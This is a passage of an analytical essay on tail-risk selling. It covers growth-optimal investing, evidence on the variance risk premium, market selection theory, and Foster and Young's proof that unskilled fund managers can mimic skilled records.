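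Peters also points to an experiment in Copenhagen. Each participant started with about $150 and made 312 choices between gambles for fixed sums, then did the same with gambles for a percentage of their wealth. The researchers estimated each participant's risk aversion, using a measure on which 0 means indifference to risk and 1 corresponds to logarithmic utility. Everyone was more risk averse when the gambles were for percentages, as the growth argument predicts. Doctor and colleagues object that the researchers paid out only ten randomly chosen rounds and kept the final sums between zero and about $560, so wealth did not really compound. Percentage gambles are also harder to work out, which could make people more cautious. Even a flawless experiment on how people choose would not settle Samuelson's argument, which was about how they may reasonably choose.

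In *The Limitations of Growth-Optimal Approaches to Decision Making Under Uncertainty*, Ford and Kay (2023) describe Peters's program as traditional growth maximization with a new metaphysical justification. Hulme, Vanhoyweghen and colleagues (2023), including Peters, answered in their *Reply* that their description rested on a theoretical misunderstanding and that laboratory results distinguish the two theories, but Ford and Kay were not persuaded.

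Peters is right that the ensemble average can badly mislead someone who reinvests. That is a mathematical point, and so is the calculation that the tail seller's wealth will shrink in the long run while the cautious investor's grows. But the advice to maximize growth also assumes that what matters is the outcome an investor will almost certainly get if she continues for long enough. People can reject that assumption without making a mistake. For example, someone might gladly accept an 80% chance of falling behind for a 5% chance of $87,000, though that preference is unusual.

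The dispute hardly matters for the example pair, though. The extra expected return from tail selling is so small that even an investor with a risk aversion of only 0.05 on the Copenhagen scale would prefer the cautious strategy to putting everything in tail selling. The dispute matters more when tail selling pays well. If the tail seller earned 10% in ordinary years instead of 7%, the expected return would be 7%, but the long-run growth rate would be 2.3%, still below the cautious strategy's 3.9%. If investors had to choose one strategy, those with a risk aversion below about 0.8 would sell tail risk, and a Kelly investor would not. If she could mix the two, even the Kelly investor would put 55% of her wealth in tail selling.

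## Whether selling insurance against crashes is overpaid or fairly paid

A Kelly investor puts almost none of her wealth into tail selling when it pays 7% in ordinary years, but more than half when it pays 10%. So the fourth premise, that the strategy is worse than its rivals once the loss is counted, depends on how much real markets pay people to bear crash risk.

Economists usually measure the pay for selling crash insurance by the variance risk premium, the average profit from selling insurance against large market moves. They compare an option's implied volatility, the size of future price swings that would make its price fair, with the volatility that follows. Swedroe, in *Volatility Risk Endures*, reports that implied volatility for the S&P 500 exceeded realized volatility 85% of the time between January 1990 and September 2014. The usual gap was about 4 percentage points.

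Variance is volatility squared, so the seller's losses can be far larger than her gains. Suppose a trader agrees to receive the square of 20% each month and pay the square of that month's actual volatility. If volatility is 16%, she gains 400 − 256 = 144 units. If a crash raises it to 60%, she loses 3,600 − 400 = 3,200 units, about as much as she gains in 22 ordinary months.

### Three explanations of the premium

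The premium may be fair pay for losing money at the worst possible time. Take the better-paid tail seller, who earns 10% in ordinary years. His expected return is 7%, three points more than the cautious strategy's, which looks like a bargain. But his bad years may also be the years when people lose their jobs and businesses fail, so that a dollar is worth more to them than usual. Compared with the cautious strategy, he gains 6 points in 97% of years and loses 94 points in the other 3%. If a dollar in a bad year is worth m ordinary dollars, the trade is exactly fair when

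0.97 × 6 = 0.03 × 94 × m

which gives m ≈ 2.1. If people value a dollar in a crash at about twice its normal worth, he isn't overpaid at all.

Rare-disaster models apply this reasoning to the whole economy. They assume a small chance each year of a collapse in consumption, and calculate what investors would pay for assets that hold their value in the collapse. The idea has some support. Bekaert, Engstrom and Ermolov (2022), in *The Variance Risk Premium in Equilibrium Models*, found that the premium is high when the worst plausible outcomes for consumption get worse. They also found that most existing models that, like these, derive asset prices from consumption don't fit the facts about the premium.

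A rival explanation is that puts have too few sellers. Pension funds and other institutions want puts to protect their shares, but few investors want to sell them. Dealers, the firms that quote option prices all day, end up selling them instead. This leaves dealers with a large, concentrated risk that they can't fully pass on, and they charge for it. On this view, the price of a put depends more on how much risk dealers can bear than on how much the average shareholder fears a crash, so an outsider who could bear the risk more easily would be overpaid for selling puts.

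People may also neglect the risk of crashes and charge too little to insure against them. Taleb has argued since 2004 that investors like steady gains with a rare large loss, which would make many options too cheap. Selection could have the same effect without this preference if sellers' good records attracted money that pushed premiums down. Of the three explanations, only underpricing implies that tail selling earns a lower average return than rival strategies.

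### Ilmanen's survey and Taleb's objections

Ilmanen (2012), in *Do Financial Markets Reward Buying or Selling Insurance and Lottery Tickets?*, surveyed research on many markets and found "unambiguous" evidence that selling insurance earned positive long-run returns and buying it did poorly. The same was true of lottery-like investments, which offer a small chance of a very large gain. Ilmanen allowed, in a passage quoted in Quantpedia's *New related paper to #6 & #7*, that crash insurance could still be useful in a portfolio because its rare gains tend to come when investors most need them.

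Taleb attacked the survey in a letter to the journal that had published it, which also printed Ilmanen's reply (Taleb and Ilmanen 2013, *Letters to the Editor*). He first objected that Ilmanen had left out the 1987 stock market crash. Omitting one crash matters a great deal for options whose strikes are far from the current price. In Taleb's example, an option that pays only after a move of 20 standard deviations would return 230,000 times what its seller earns on a quiet day. That is about 900 years of trading days, so one such crash every 900 years would cancel all the seller's gains. To rule out that frequency, an investor would need about 2,700 years without such a crash by the rule of three, or more than 2,000 by Taleb's own figure.

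His numbers are much less extreme for options closer to the market price. An option 12 standard deviations away would return 5,000 times the daily gain, or about 20 years of gains. Ruling out a crash every 20 years takes about 60 years without one, which is still longer than the options data cover.

Taleb also pointed out that a seller can be ruined without a crash, because the price of insurance can jump. When implied volatility quadruples, an option with a strike at the current market price costs 4 times as much, and one with a strike 15 standard deviations away costs about 3,300 times as much. He counted at least six such quadruplings in 25 years. By his account, this is how the speculator Victor Niederhoffer went bust, and the options that ruined his fund expired worthless a few weeks later. A study based on holding those options until they expired would have shown a profit.

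Taleb's other main complaint was that the survey ignored bank lending. A bank that makes a loan collects interest and bears a small chance of a large loss, so he counts lending as tail selling. He cited an International Monetary Fund estimate of more than $5 trillion in losses from 2008, and claimed that these losses would cancel every gain from tail selling in history. He gave no estimate of those gains, and a fair comparison would have to include all the interest banks earned on repaid loans.

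Ilmanen answered that he had never advised anyone to sell insurance. He had concluded that selling it earned positive long-run returns and that sellers tended to suffer sharp losses in bad times. He was surprised that Taleb had ignored the second conclusion, since it is the best argument for the options Taleb likes to buy. He also thought Taleb was treating "plausible speculations" as certainties.

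The two sides disagreed less than their tone suggests. Taleb accepted that options with strikes near the current price are "patently expensive", and said he used to sell them himself. They still disagreed about the price of options with strikes far from the current price. Taleb's own arithmetic weakens both sides' cases, because if a few decades of data can't show that selling those options is safe, they can't show that the options are cheap either.

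### A put made out of shares

*The Decline of the Variance Risk Premium* (Dew-Becker and Giglio, 2025) studies crash insurance over a much longer period by comparing traded put options with synthetic ones, which an investor could in principle make by trading shares.

Suppose the market stands at 100 and a trader wants to replicate a put with a strike of 95. She starts by shorting a small number of shares, which means borrowing and selling them in the hope of buying them back for less. If the market falls, she increases this bet every day, until she is short the full value of the index when the market is well below 95. If the market rises, she reduces the bet. In a long slide, her gains grow much as a put's would. If the market falls and then recovers, she has sold at low prices and bought back at higher ones. Those small losses take the place of the premium she would pay for a real put.

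Dew-Becker and Giglio calculated the monthly results of this strategy from 1926 to 2022. Each day's position depended only on earlier prices, with a day's delay. The synthetic puts made large gains in the five worst market falls of the period, and their returns were more than 90% correlated with those of real puts. Trading costs would have made the strategy impractical for most of the century, but its results can still be calculated from daily share prices alone.

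They then measured each put's alpha, the return beyond what its exposure to the market would explain. A put gains when the market falls, so its buyer should expect to lose money on average even at a fair price. A negative alpha means that buyers lost more than this exposure would explain, and sellers gained more. To compare alphas, they divided each one by the volatility of the part of the return unrelated to the market, which gives the information ratio.

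From August 1987 to May 2012, buyers of real puts with strikes 5% below the market had an information ratio of −0.6. Selling these puts was therefore roughly as rewarding, for its risk, as owning shares. The period includes the 1987 crash, which Taleb accused Ilmanen of omitting, but sellers still came out well ahead, at least with strikes this close to the market.

After May 2012 the ratio was 0.09, and the sellers' advantage had disappeared. Most of the change came before the Covid crash of 2020, so the crash alone can't explain it. The synthetic puts' alpha was close to zero throughout and was not significantly negative in any ten-year period.

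The synthetic result is evidence against the view that shareholders pay heavily to avoid crashes. A synthetic put is a strategy of betting against the market after it has fallen. If falling prices made the average shareholder much more fearful, she would demand higher returns to keep holding shares, and the market would tend to rebound. The synthetic put would then lose money on average and have a negative alpha.

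This reasoning has a gap, because a synthetic put works only if prices fall gradually enough for the investor to keep adjusting her position. In a sudden collapse a real put would pay in full and a synthetic one might not, so buyers may have paid extra for protection against a disaster that has never happened, which is another peso problem. Dew-Becker and Giglio acknowledge this. *The Price of Variance Risk*, an earlier paper they wrote with Le and Rodriguez, found that investors pay for protection from extreme shocks but not from news that a disaster has become more likely.

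Fear of a sudden collapse doesn't easily explain why the premium shrank. Dew-Becker and Giglio found no clear trend in the size of sudden market jumps, and market returns became more skewed toward large falls. If buyers had been paying to insure against that risk, the premium should have grown.

### Why the sellers' advantage faded

Dew-Becker and Giglio think dealers' limits explain the old premium, and that those limits eased. A dealer who has sold puts protects herself by selling shares as the market falls, much like the maker of a synthetic put. According to *Risk Preferences Implied by Synthetic Options* (Dew-Becker and Giglio, 2023), the futures that dealers sell for this purpose traded at times 20% below the index in the 1987 crash. A dealer who had to sell at that price took a huge loss. In autumn 2008, the gap never exceeded about 5%. Trading costs also fell.

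Dealers also had less risk to hedge. The usual measure of that risk is gamma, the rate at which a dealer's hedge must change as the market moves. A dealer with negative gamma has to sell after the market falls and buy after it rises, and loses money each time. Dealers' total gamma in S&P 500 options was strongly negative until around the financial crisis, and then rose to about zero.

Dew-Becker and Giglio suggest that hedge funds and ordinary investors took over some of the option selling. Their simple model of the effect has two types of investor, one that wants to buy options and one that would like to sell them. When neither type can sell, the keenest buyers set the price and options are expensive. When everyone can sell, the overpricing disappears. Synthetic options earn no premium in either case.

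A June 2026 version of Dew-Becker and Giglio's work extends the data to 2025 and again finds a break around 2012. They call the result "one more example of the performance of a trading strategy decaying" after researchers publicize it (quoted in Harbourfront Technologies, *Is the VRP Still the Same Risk Premium?*, 2026).

If they are right, the strategy's good record attracted more sellers, who competed away the extra pay while the loss in a crash stayed as large. In 2012 an investor could have studied 25 years of option returns, including the crashes of 1987 and 2008, and concluded correctly that sellers had been well paid, but she would have been wrong to expect the same over the next ten years. This is a different problem from a record that omits the loss, and a longer record doesn't fix it.

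### Evidence that the premium survives

Other recent work still finds a premium. Dickerson, Fournier and colleagues (2025), in *Systematic Variance Risk Everywhere in Equity Option Markets*, studied options on indexes, single companies and exchange-traded funds. In all three markets, investors who bought protection against rising market variance paid a similar price for it through lower returns.

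This contradicts Dew-Becker and Giglio less than it seems to. Variance rises when shares fall, so anyone who sells insurance against it takes on some of the risk of owning shares and should earn a premium for that. They claim only that sellers no longer earn anything beyond that premium. A seller could still make money on average, but an investor could get the same reward by holding more shares.

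Using data on dealers' positions from 2011 to 2023, Terstegge (2025) confirms in *Intermediary Option Pricing* that dealers' gamma was near zero or slightly positive for small market moves. But dealers had sold many more puts than they had bought, nearly all with strikes far below the market, so their gamma would become strongly negative after a 10% fall. The standard measure did not capture this tail risk on their own books. A 10% fall overnight would cost them about twice the value of their option holdings unless they sold about $8 billion of shares or futures, but the main futures contract trades less than $1 billion an hour for most of the night.

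Terstegge tested whether this overnight danger explains the premium. Around 2006, overnight trading in shares and futures grew rapidly on weeknights, but markets stayed largely closed at weekends. Before then, buyers of puts with strikes below the market who hedged against small moves lost an average of 1.4% of the option's price per weekday and 2.3% per weekend. Afterwards they lost 0.5% per weekday and 5.0% per weekend. Terstegge attributes the larger weekend loss to greater fear after the 2008 crisis.

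A crash on a Tuesday night would hurt shareholders about as much as one on a Sunday, so fear of crashes alone can't explain why weeknight insurance became so much cheaper than weekend insurance. The dealers' ability to trade can explain the difference. Terstegge therefore largely agrees with Dew-Becker and Giglio about the cause of the premium.

The two studies differ more on whether the extra pay for selling puts has disappeared. In Terstegge's data, buyers' daily loss, averaged over the week, hardly changed, going from about 1.6% to 1.4%. But the later figure includes the years from 2006 to 2012, when Dew-Becker and Giglio also find that puts were expensive, and the two studies use different options. The extra pay has probably largely disappeared for puts with strike prices near the market price and lasted longer for those with strike prices far below it, where dealers are still exposed.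 The historical record is also least informative about those far-below-market puts.

Option traders have noticed the decline too. In *The curious case of the missing volatility risk premium*, the investment firm Capstone estimates that the short-term premium on the S&P 500 has averaged zero since the Covid turmoil. Others in the business think the premium comes and goes, according to *The options experts who think vol selling is a broken trade*.

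### How much pay is enough?

Whether the pay is fair also depends on how much of the risk an investor already holds. In the example pair, a Kelly investor putting her first few dollars into tail selling needs it to beat the cautious strategy by 2.9 points in ordinary years. To keep half her wealth in it, she needs 5.4 points, because a bad year would take a large part of her wealth and each dollar she had left would matter more to her.

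Jurek and Stafford (2013), in *The Cost of Capital for Alternative Investments*, applied this idea to hedge funds. They found that selling puts on the S&P 500 and holding the rest in cash closely matched the pre-fee returns of broad hedge fund indexes from 1996 to 2010, including the losses of 1998 and 2008. They then asked what return an investor should require for holding a large amount of this risk. This mattered in practice because Ivy League universities had 40% of their endowments in hedge funds and other alternative investments in 2010, while such investments made up only about 2% of the world's wealth.

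A standard way to calculate a fund's required return is to multiply its average sensitivity to the market by the reward for owning shares. For hedge funds, this gave about 3% a year above the safe rate. They had earned more than 6%, so they appeared to earn more than required. But the calculation treats a fund's sensitivity as constant, whereas a put seller's losses accelerate as the market falls. It also assumes that the investor is adding only a small amount of the fund to a diversified portfolio.

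Jurek and Stafford dropped both assumptions. For an endowment with 35 to 50% of its money in hedge funds, they estimated a required return of 6.9 to 8.7%. This turned the hedge funds' apparent outperformance into a shortfall of 0.6 to 2.5% a year, too small to distinguish from zero. Selling the puts directly would have earned these investors about 3.5 to 4 percentage points a year more than the hedge funds did, mostly by avoiding fees. Even with that higher return, an investor with half her money in put selling would have earned roughly the return required for the risk, though one with a smaller share would have been clearly overpaid.

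These figures depend on the assumed risk of a crash. Jurek and Stafford based their estimate of that risk on past returns, with a severe monthly loss about every five years, and say that the required return would be higher if the true tail were worse. Their result also predates most of the decline that Dew-Becker and Giglio found. An endowment that required 7% for this risk in 2010 would have had even less reason to hold so much of it ten years later.

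In the published version, which uses data to 2012, Jurek and Stafford conclude that the high returns fit a market in which a small group of investors specializes in bearing crash risk. This brings the fair-pay and scarce-seller explanations closer together, because a premium that is fair for a specialist who holds a lot of that risk can be generous for a newcomer who holds a little.

### Fair pay and a misleading record

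Over ten ordinary years, the tail seller who earns 10% a year turns $100 into $259, while the cautious investor ends with $148. A client who sees only those years will credit the seller with an advantage of 6 points a year, even if the premiums he collects are no more than fair compensation for the risk. If she then gives him all her money, it will grow more slowly in the long run than it would have in the cautious strategy.

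So the argument does not need the claim that crash insurance is too cheap, which has the least evidence behind it. Sellers of ordinary index puts were paid well for many years, and the fourth premise was false for anyone who sold them in moderation. The premise holds when clients take on more of the risk than the pay justifies, which a track record with no crash loss encourages them to do. It also holds when a manager charges a high fee for the strategy as though it were skill, since Jurek and Stafford's investors could have sold the puts themselves.

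## When markets select for growth and when they select for luck

An investor who manages only her own money can't win clients with a misleading record. If she underestimates the risk of a crash, she bears the loss and has less to invest afterwards. Economists have long argued that such losses should move wealth from people who misjudge risk to people who judge it well. They often do, but the process can take centuries when the losses are rare.

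### The market selection hypothesis

Blume and Easley (2007), in *Market Competition and Selection*, trace the idea to Armen Alchian, who wrote in 1950 that "realized profits, not maximum profits, are the mark of success". Alchian gave luck a large role. Milton Friedman argued more boldly in 1953 that firms that happen to maximize their returns prosper and expand while the others shrink, so economists can assume that the survivors behave as if they were rational. In the 1960s Eugene Fama and Paul Cootner applied similar reasoning to investors, arguing that good forecasters grow rich and their forecasts then carry more weight in prices. Blume and Easley named this the market selection hypothesis.

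*The Market Organism* (Blume and Easley, 2006) works through a small market that shows how the process operates, and its example can be adapted to crashes. Suppose two traders have equal wealth. One correctly puts the chance of a crash at 3% a year, and the other, an optimist, puts it at 1%. They trade two contracts, one that pays $1 if there is a crash and one that pays $1 if there isn't. With logarithmic utility, the share of her savings that each trader spends on the crash contract equals the chance she gives a crash, and she spends the rest on the other. Each contract's price is then the average of the traders' probabilities that it will pay, weighted by wealth, so the crash contract costs 2 cents and the other costs 98.

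In a calm year, the optimist's wealth grows by about 1% (a factor of 0.99/0.98), and the accurate trader's shrinks by about 1%. In a crash, the accurate trader gains 50% and the optimist loses 50%. After ten calm years the optimist owns 55% of the wealth, and a crash in year eleven cuts that to 29%. The accurate trader gains on the optimist by an average of 1.3% a year and will eventually own everything, but the optimist's share would typically take about 350 years to fall to 1%.

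Blume and Easley point out that these wealth shares change exactly as a person's beliefs would under Bayes' rule. Someone who began by thinking 1% and 3% equally likely would, after ten calm years, put a 55% probability on 1%, the wrong figure. So this market corrects mistakes about crash risk no faster than a person applying Bayes' rule to the same record.

### What the theorems require

In 1992 Blume and Easley proved that if one trader's rule for saving and investing makes her share of wealth grow fastest on average, she ends up with all the wealth. A trader has such a rule if she has correct beliefs and logarithmic utility and saves at least as large a fraction of her wealth as anyone else. This is the Kelly criterion, adapted to prices that depend on what all traders do. But Blume and Easley stress in *Market Selection and Asset Pricing* (2008) that a rational trader with other preferences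 can lose everything to someone whose rule no rational person would choose.

*Survival investment strategies in a continuous-time market model with competition* (Zhitlukhin, 2019) constructs a strategy that always keeps a positive share of the market's wealth, whatever its rivals do. But an investor must know the true odds of every payoff, including the rare ones, to follow it.

Alvaro Sandroni (2000) and Blume and Easley, in *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?* (2006), came closer to Friedman's claim. They let traders choose how much to save and assumed that markets are complete, meaning that people can trade every risk. If the economy's total resources also stay within fixed bounds and everyone is equally patient, the traders with the most accurate beliefs win, however much they dislike risk.

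This happens because traders sell claims on wealth in outcomes they think won't occur. The optimist in the small market thinks crashes come once a century, so he considers an average of three a century practically impossible over a long enough period. He sells his claims on wealth in histories with that many crashes to the accurate trader, who ends up with the wealth because crashes do average three a century.

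Patience can make up for bad beliefs, however. Suppose the accurate trader values consumption next year at 96% of consumption this year. If the optimist values it at more than 97.3%, he saves enough to win.

The result can also fail when people cannot trade every risk. Blume and Easley give an example with two traders who start out roughly equal and save by buying a single asset. The asset doubles their money each period, but one trader always expects it to triple, so he saves more. By the tenth period, the trader with correct beliefs has only 2.5% of their combined wealth. She would win if she could bet against his forecast, but no such contract exists. Blume and Easley admit that the example is contrived, but people who fear a crash often can't trade a contract on that exact risk and may only be able to stay out of the market.

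### Traders who underestimate risk

De Long, Shleifer and colleagues (1991) challenged Friedman more directly in *The Survival of Noise Traders in Financial Markets*. Noise traders trade on mistaken beliefs, and those in the model misjudge how much returns vary. They can take too much risk and spend more than rational investors do, yet end up with most of the wealth with probability close to one.

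This is possible because many rational investors take less risk than the fastest growth requires. Consider the better-paid tail seller, who earns 10% in ordinary years, and investors with the utility function −1/W, who are more cautious than a Kelly investor. The true chance of a bad year is 3%, and the investors differ only in what they believe that chance to be.

| Believed chance of a bad year | Share in tail selling | Long-run growth rate |
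|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10% | 4.2% |
| 3% (correct) | 32% | 4.7% |
| 1.5% | 55% | 4.9% |
| 0.5% | 78% | 4.5% |

The investor who thinks the risk is half its true size sees her wealth grow fastest, because her mistake offsets her caution. An investor who almost ignores the risk takes too much of it and falls behind.

Both the table and De Long and colleagues' model assume that prices don't respond to what these investors do. Blume and Easley object that the traders in the model are therefore not really trading with each other. If people who underestimated crashes came to own most of the market, they would sell insurance too cheaply, and rational traders could profit by buying it. *Noise Trader Risk in Financial Markets* (De Long, Shleifer and colleagues, 1989) presents an earlier model in which noise traders do move prices, and their unpredictable opinions make it risky to bet against them. But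 that model fixes the number of noise traders, so it can't show whether they would survive.

Kogan, Ross and colleagues (2004), in *The Price Impact and Survival of Irrational Traders*, found that accurate traders could lose even when prices respond. When both traders are more cautious than a Kelly investor, a moderate optimist ends up with all the wealth, while pessimists and extreme optimists lose theirs. Traders in this model spend nothing until the end. If they spend along the way, their beliefs also affect how much they save, and mistaken beliefs can hurt them through their saving. Kogan, Ross and colleagues (2009), in *Market Selection*, found that in that case traders with better forecasts win if either the economy's resources or people's relative risk aversion stays within bounds.

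So mistaken optimism about risk can be profitable, even permanently, but only if it is moderate and particular conditions hold. For most tail selling, a more practical problem is that the theorems take a long time to apply.

### Ten calm years and a crash

Suppose the tail sellers and cautious investors in the original example start with equal wealth and reinvest everything. After ten years without a loss, the tail sellers have $197 for every $148 the cautious investors have, or 57% of the two groups' combined wealth. If a crash hits all the tail sellers in year eleven, they have $20 for every $154 the cautious investors have, or 11%.

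The tail sellers would need another 73 years without a loss to own half the wealth again, and they have only an 11% chance of such a run. But they have a 74% chance of avoiding a loss in the first ten years. Someone who checks after ten years will therefore usually find that wealth has moved toward the strategy with the lower long-run growth rate.

Li (2022), in *Three Essays in Macroeconomics and Finance*, found the same pattern in a model fitted to American data, including the Great Depression, the 2008 crisis and the Covid pandemic. Some of Li's investors learn about disaster risk in the standard Bayesian way, while others start with exaggerated fears. The fearful investors' share of wealth falls slowly in normal times, then rises sharply in a disaster. Li warns against reading too much into short-run shifts in wealth. Even 100 years of data would give the fearful investors little reason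 to change their minds.

In another essay, Li proves that market selection works despite rare disasters when people have logarithmic utility, even if they can't trade every risk. The proof concerns the very long run, so it does not conflict with the first result.

### Shared and independent losses

A crash in year eleven is damaging because it hits every tail seller at once. If 1,000 tail sellers had independent luck, about 30 of them would lose 90% of their money in the first year, and another 30 or so in the second. After ten years, the group would hold about 50.2% of the wealth instead of 57%. Nobody who looked at all 1,000 results would think the strategy was safe. Selection works much better on independent losses because even a short record includes many of them.

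Independent losses also protect the group, though, because no single year nearly wipes it out. De Long and colleagues used this to argue that noise traders could survive as a group. Most might do badly, but a lucky few would grow rich enough to maintain the group's share.

Blume and Easley reply that this reasoning misuses the law of large numbers. An infinite group of traders always has enough lucky members to maintain its share, but in any finite group every trader eventually stops being lucky, and the group's share falls to zero. They consider only the finite case relevant, because real economies have finitely many traders.

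They are right about the mathematics, but real economies don't last forever. In the example pair, 1,000 tail sellers with independent luck would hold about 52% of the wealth on average after a century, and it would take 227 years for the expected number who had never had a bad year to fall below one. De Long and colleagues' description is therefore closer to what would happen over any period that matters to investors, though it doesn't apply to people who sell insurance against the same stock market crash.

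When there are very many traders, luck can decide who survives in the long run. Massari (2014), in *Market Selection in Large Economies... Its just a matter of Luck!*, compares a group that learns from experience with a stubborn group whose members never change their beliefs. The stubborn group is so large that its beliefs cover every possible probability, so some member is always close to the truth by accident. If traders are less risk averse than a Kelly investor, the stubborn group saves more and drives out the learners. Prices still become accurate because the survivors happen to hold nearly correct beliefs, but their wealth isn't evidence that they knew anything.

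### New entrants and limited liability

People also enter and leave markets. Suppose that after the crash in year eleven, 5% of everyone's wealth passes to newcomers each year, perhaps through inheritance, and the newcomers split it equally between the two strategies. The tail sellers then regain half the wealth in 28 calm years instead of 73. Bad years come every 33 years on average, so the tail sellers will often have recovered before the next one. With a steady supply of newcomers, tail selling never disappears, however badly each generation of tail sellers does.

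New firms can also make survival a poor sign of profit. Dutta and Radner (1999) studied firms whose owners choose how much of the earnings to take as dividends. An owner who maximizes the expected total of dividends, with later ones discounted, leaves only a limited amount of capital in the firm, so a run of losses eventually bankrupts it. Firms that follow some other rules have a chance of surviving forever. If new firms are varied enough, practically none of the old ones will be profit maximizers.

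The companies that last have kept more capital than their owners' interests required, which counts against the idea that competition favors hidden tail risk. But an owner can profit from a company that fails. Suppose she puts $100 into a company that sells tail risk and takes out the $7 gain every year. She has a 63% chance of getting through 15 ordinary years, by which time she has withdrawn $105. If the company then loses $90, she is still ahead.

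Limited liability also helps her, because it means a company's owners can lose what they put in but don't have to pay its remaining debts. Suppose a company makes the leveraged bond investment described earlier, with $10 of its owner's money and a $90 loan at 4%. If the bonds fall by 20%, the company has $84.30 and owes $93.60. The owner loses her $10, and the lenders lose $9.30. The company fails with or without limited liability, but the rule lets her keep her other property, including past dividends, and use it to start another company.

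Lenders who expected this would charge more than 4%. To know how much more, they would have to estimate the chance of a 20% fall, and after a long calm period they could learn little about that from their records.

### Bet-hedging

The mathematics of market selection is similar to that of natural selection. Norman shows that under certain conditions, including logarithmic utility, traders' shares of consumption follow the replicator dynamics, a standard equation for how competing types spread in a population.

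Biologists call traits bet-hedging when they lower average success but improve survival in bad years. *Adaptive Bet-Hedging Revisited* (Tal and Tran, 2020) lists bacteria that survive antibiotics and desert plants that leave some of their seeds dormant each winter as likely examples. But Tal and Tran warn that clear cases in the wild are hard to identify. A mixture of behaviors may come from genetically different individuals rather than from one type that spreads its risks.

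In a 2009 laboratory experiment, Beaumont and co-authors watched bet-hedging evolve. They grew 12 lines of bacteria in conditions that changed each round to favor forms different from those that had just succeeded. At first the bacteria adapted through new mutations. Then, in two of the lines, a type evolved whose offspring switched at random between two forms, so some were always ready for the next change. Selection can therefore favor caution over short-term success. But conditions in this experiment changed every round, so a type that couldn't adapt failed almost at once.

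Tal and Tran also modeled contests that last a fixed number of generations, in which two lineages start with random population sizes and the larger one at the end wins. In their model, the growth-maximizing strategy is the best reply to itself, however short the contest, as long as the risk of extinction is low. In the example pair, the tail seller beats the cautious strategy in 74% of ten-year contests if both start equal, but in only 47% if each starts with a random amount between zero and twice the average. Tail selling does best when any lead in growth, however small, is enough to win, because differences in starting size often outweigh the tail seller's modest lead after ten good years but seldom make up for a 90% loss.

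Population size also matters when events are very rare. King and Masel showed in 2007 that natural selection may be too weak to preserve an adaptation to such an event. In a small population, a trait can die out by chance before the event that would have made it useful. As a rough guide, their model requires more individuals than the average number of generations between events, so an event that comes once in a million generations requires a population of more than a million. Almost any population is large enough for an event that comes once in 33 generations.

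## How fund managers can imitate skill by selling tail risk

Unlike a trader who bets her own wealth, a hedge fund manager mostly loses other people's money in a crash, and he usually keeps the fees he collected in the calm years before it. Foster and Young (2007), in *The Hedge Fund Game*, proved that a manager with no skill can use this arrangement to imitate the record of a very good one if his investors see his returns but not his positions. That condition often holds because hedge funds only have to give investors regular audited statements of gains and losses, as Foster and Young noted in a 2008 update.

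### Two and twenty

The usual hedge fund fee is "two and twenty". Each year the manager takes 2% of the money in the fund, plus 20% of any gain above a benchmark such as the interest on government bonds. If a $100 million fund beats its benchmark by 10%, the manager earns $4 million. If the fund loses half its value, the manager still earns $2 million and bears none of the loss.

*Everyone Wants a Wounded Lion* (Levine, 2025) compares this kind of pay to a call option on the client's returns, which pays its owner when a price rises above a set level. Selling tail risk suits such a contract because it earns the manager a bonus in almost every year, and he only misses a bonus in the year of the crash.

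### Oz's five-year fund

Foster and Young invented a manager called Oz, who raises $100 million and promises to beat one-year government bonds by at least 10% a year. His fund will run for five years, and investors can leave at the end of any year.

Oz sells options that each pay $1 million if a certain event happens by the end of the year. He picks an event with a 10% chance, such as an unusually large rise in the S&P 500, so a fair price for each option is $100,000. He puts his initial $100 million and the money from selling the options into Treasury bills, which are short-term loans to the American government, and sells only as many options as he could pay in full. If he sells c options, he could owe c million dollars and would have 100 + 0.1c million to pay it, so he solves c = 100 + 0.1c and sells about 111.

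The bills pay 4%, so the $111.1 million grows to about $115.5 million in a year. In nine years out of ten the event doesn't happen, and the fund earns 15.5% on the investors' $100 million. Oz takes 2% of the fund and a fifth of the 11.5 points above the benchmark, which leaves the investors with a return of 11.2%. In the one year in ten when the event does happen, he owes the option buyers $111 million, and the investors are left with about $4.5 million.

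The chance of five years without a crash is 0.9⁵, or 59%. In that case, every $100 grows to $170 after fees, compared with $122 in Treasury bills, and nobody has reason to suspect Oz. His expected fees over the five years total more than $19 million. They hardly change from year to year, because the growth of a surviving fund almost exactly offsets the chance that it has already crashed. His investors' expected return is about 4% before fees, the same as from the bills, and less than 1% after fees. If the fund crashes, he can start another under a new name.

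Investors take a positive alpha as a sign of skill. Oz, a fund manager invented by Foster and Young, produces a fake alpha that looks the same in his track record but comes from hidden tail risk. Foster and Young kept his scheme simple to make the arithmetic clear. Lo's imaginary put-selling fund works on the same principle but looks more like ordinary trading.

### How to match any record

Let x be the factor by which a fund beats its benchmark in a given year, so that x = 1.05 means 5% better. Foster and Young proved that a manager with no skill can produce any series of such factors x₁, x₂, …, x_T, each at least 1, with probability 1/(x₁ × x₂ × … × x_T).

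The proof is easiest with Treasury bills as the benchmark and with everything counted in bills instead of dollars.

1. At the start of the year the fund holds w bills, and the manager wants to end the year with x times as many.
2. He chooses an event with probability 1 − 1/x and sells options on it. Each option obliges him to hand over one bill if the event happens, so its fair price is 1 − 1/x bills.
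3. He sells as many options as he can cover. After selling c of them he holds w + c(1 − 1/x) bills and may have to hand over c. Setting these equal gives c = xw.
4. With probability 1/x the event doesn't happen. He keeps all xw bills and has beaten the benchmark by exactly the factor x. Otherwise he hands over everything, and the fund is worthless.
5. He does the same every year with a new event. His chance of succeeding in all T years is the product of the yearly chances, 1/(x₁ × x₂ × … × x_T).

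The manager can imitate these returns without knowing how a skilled rival would earn them, as long as he finds buyers who will pay a fair price for the options. If they overpay, as buyers of index puts did for many years, his odds are even better.

This table from Foster and Young gives the chance that an imitator gets through without a crash.

| Excess return a year | 5 years | 10 years | 20 years |
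|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95% | 91% | 82% |
| 3% | 86% | 74% | 55% |
| 5% | 78% | 61% | 38% |
| 10% | 62% | 39% | 15% |
| 20% | 40% | 16% | 3% |

An imitator who aims to beat the benchmark by a small margin is therefore likely to succeed. Suppose a skilled manager beats the benchmark by 3% every year for ten years. An imitator with a fund of the same size has a 74% chance of matching her record, so on average he earns at least 74% of her fees. But her fund ends up 34% larger than it would have been if it had only matched the benchmark, while his is on average no larger. His investors therefore pay at least as much in fees per dollar of expected final value as hers do.

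### Thirty-eight years of returns

No unskilled manager can succeed with a higher probability than the theorem gives. Fair bets leave a fund's average value unchanged, so a fund that starts at $1 can't end above $20, relative to its benchmark, more than one time in twenty. Markov's inequality is the general form of this rule.

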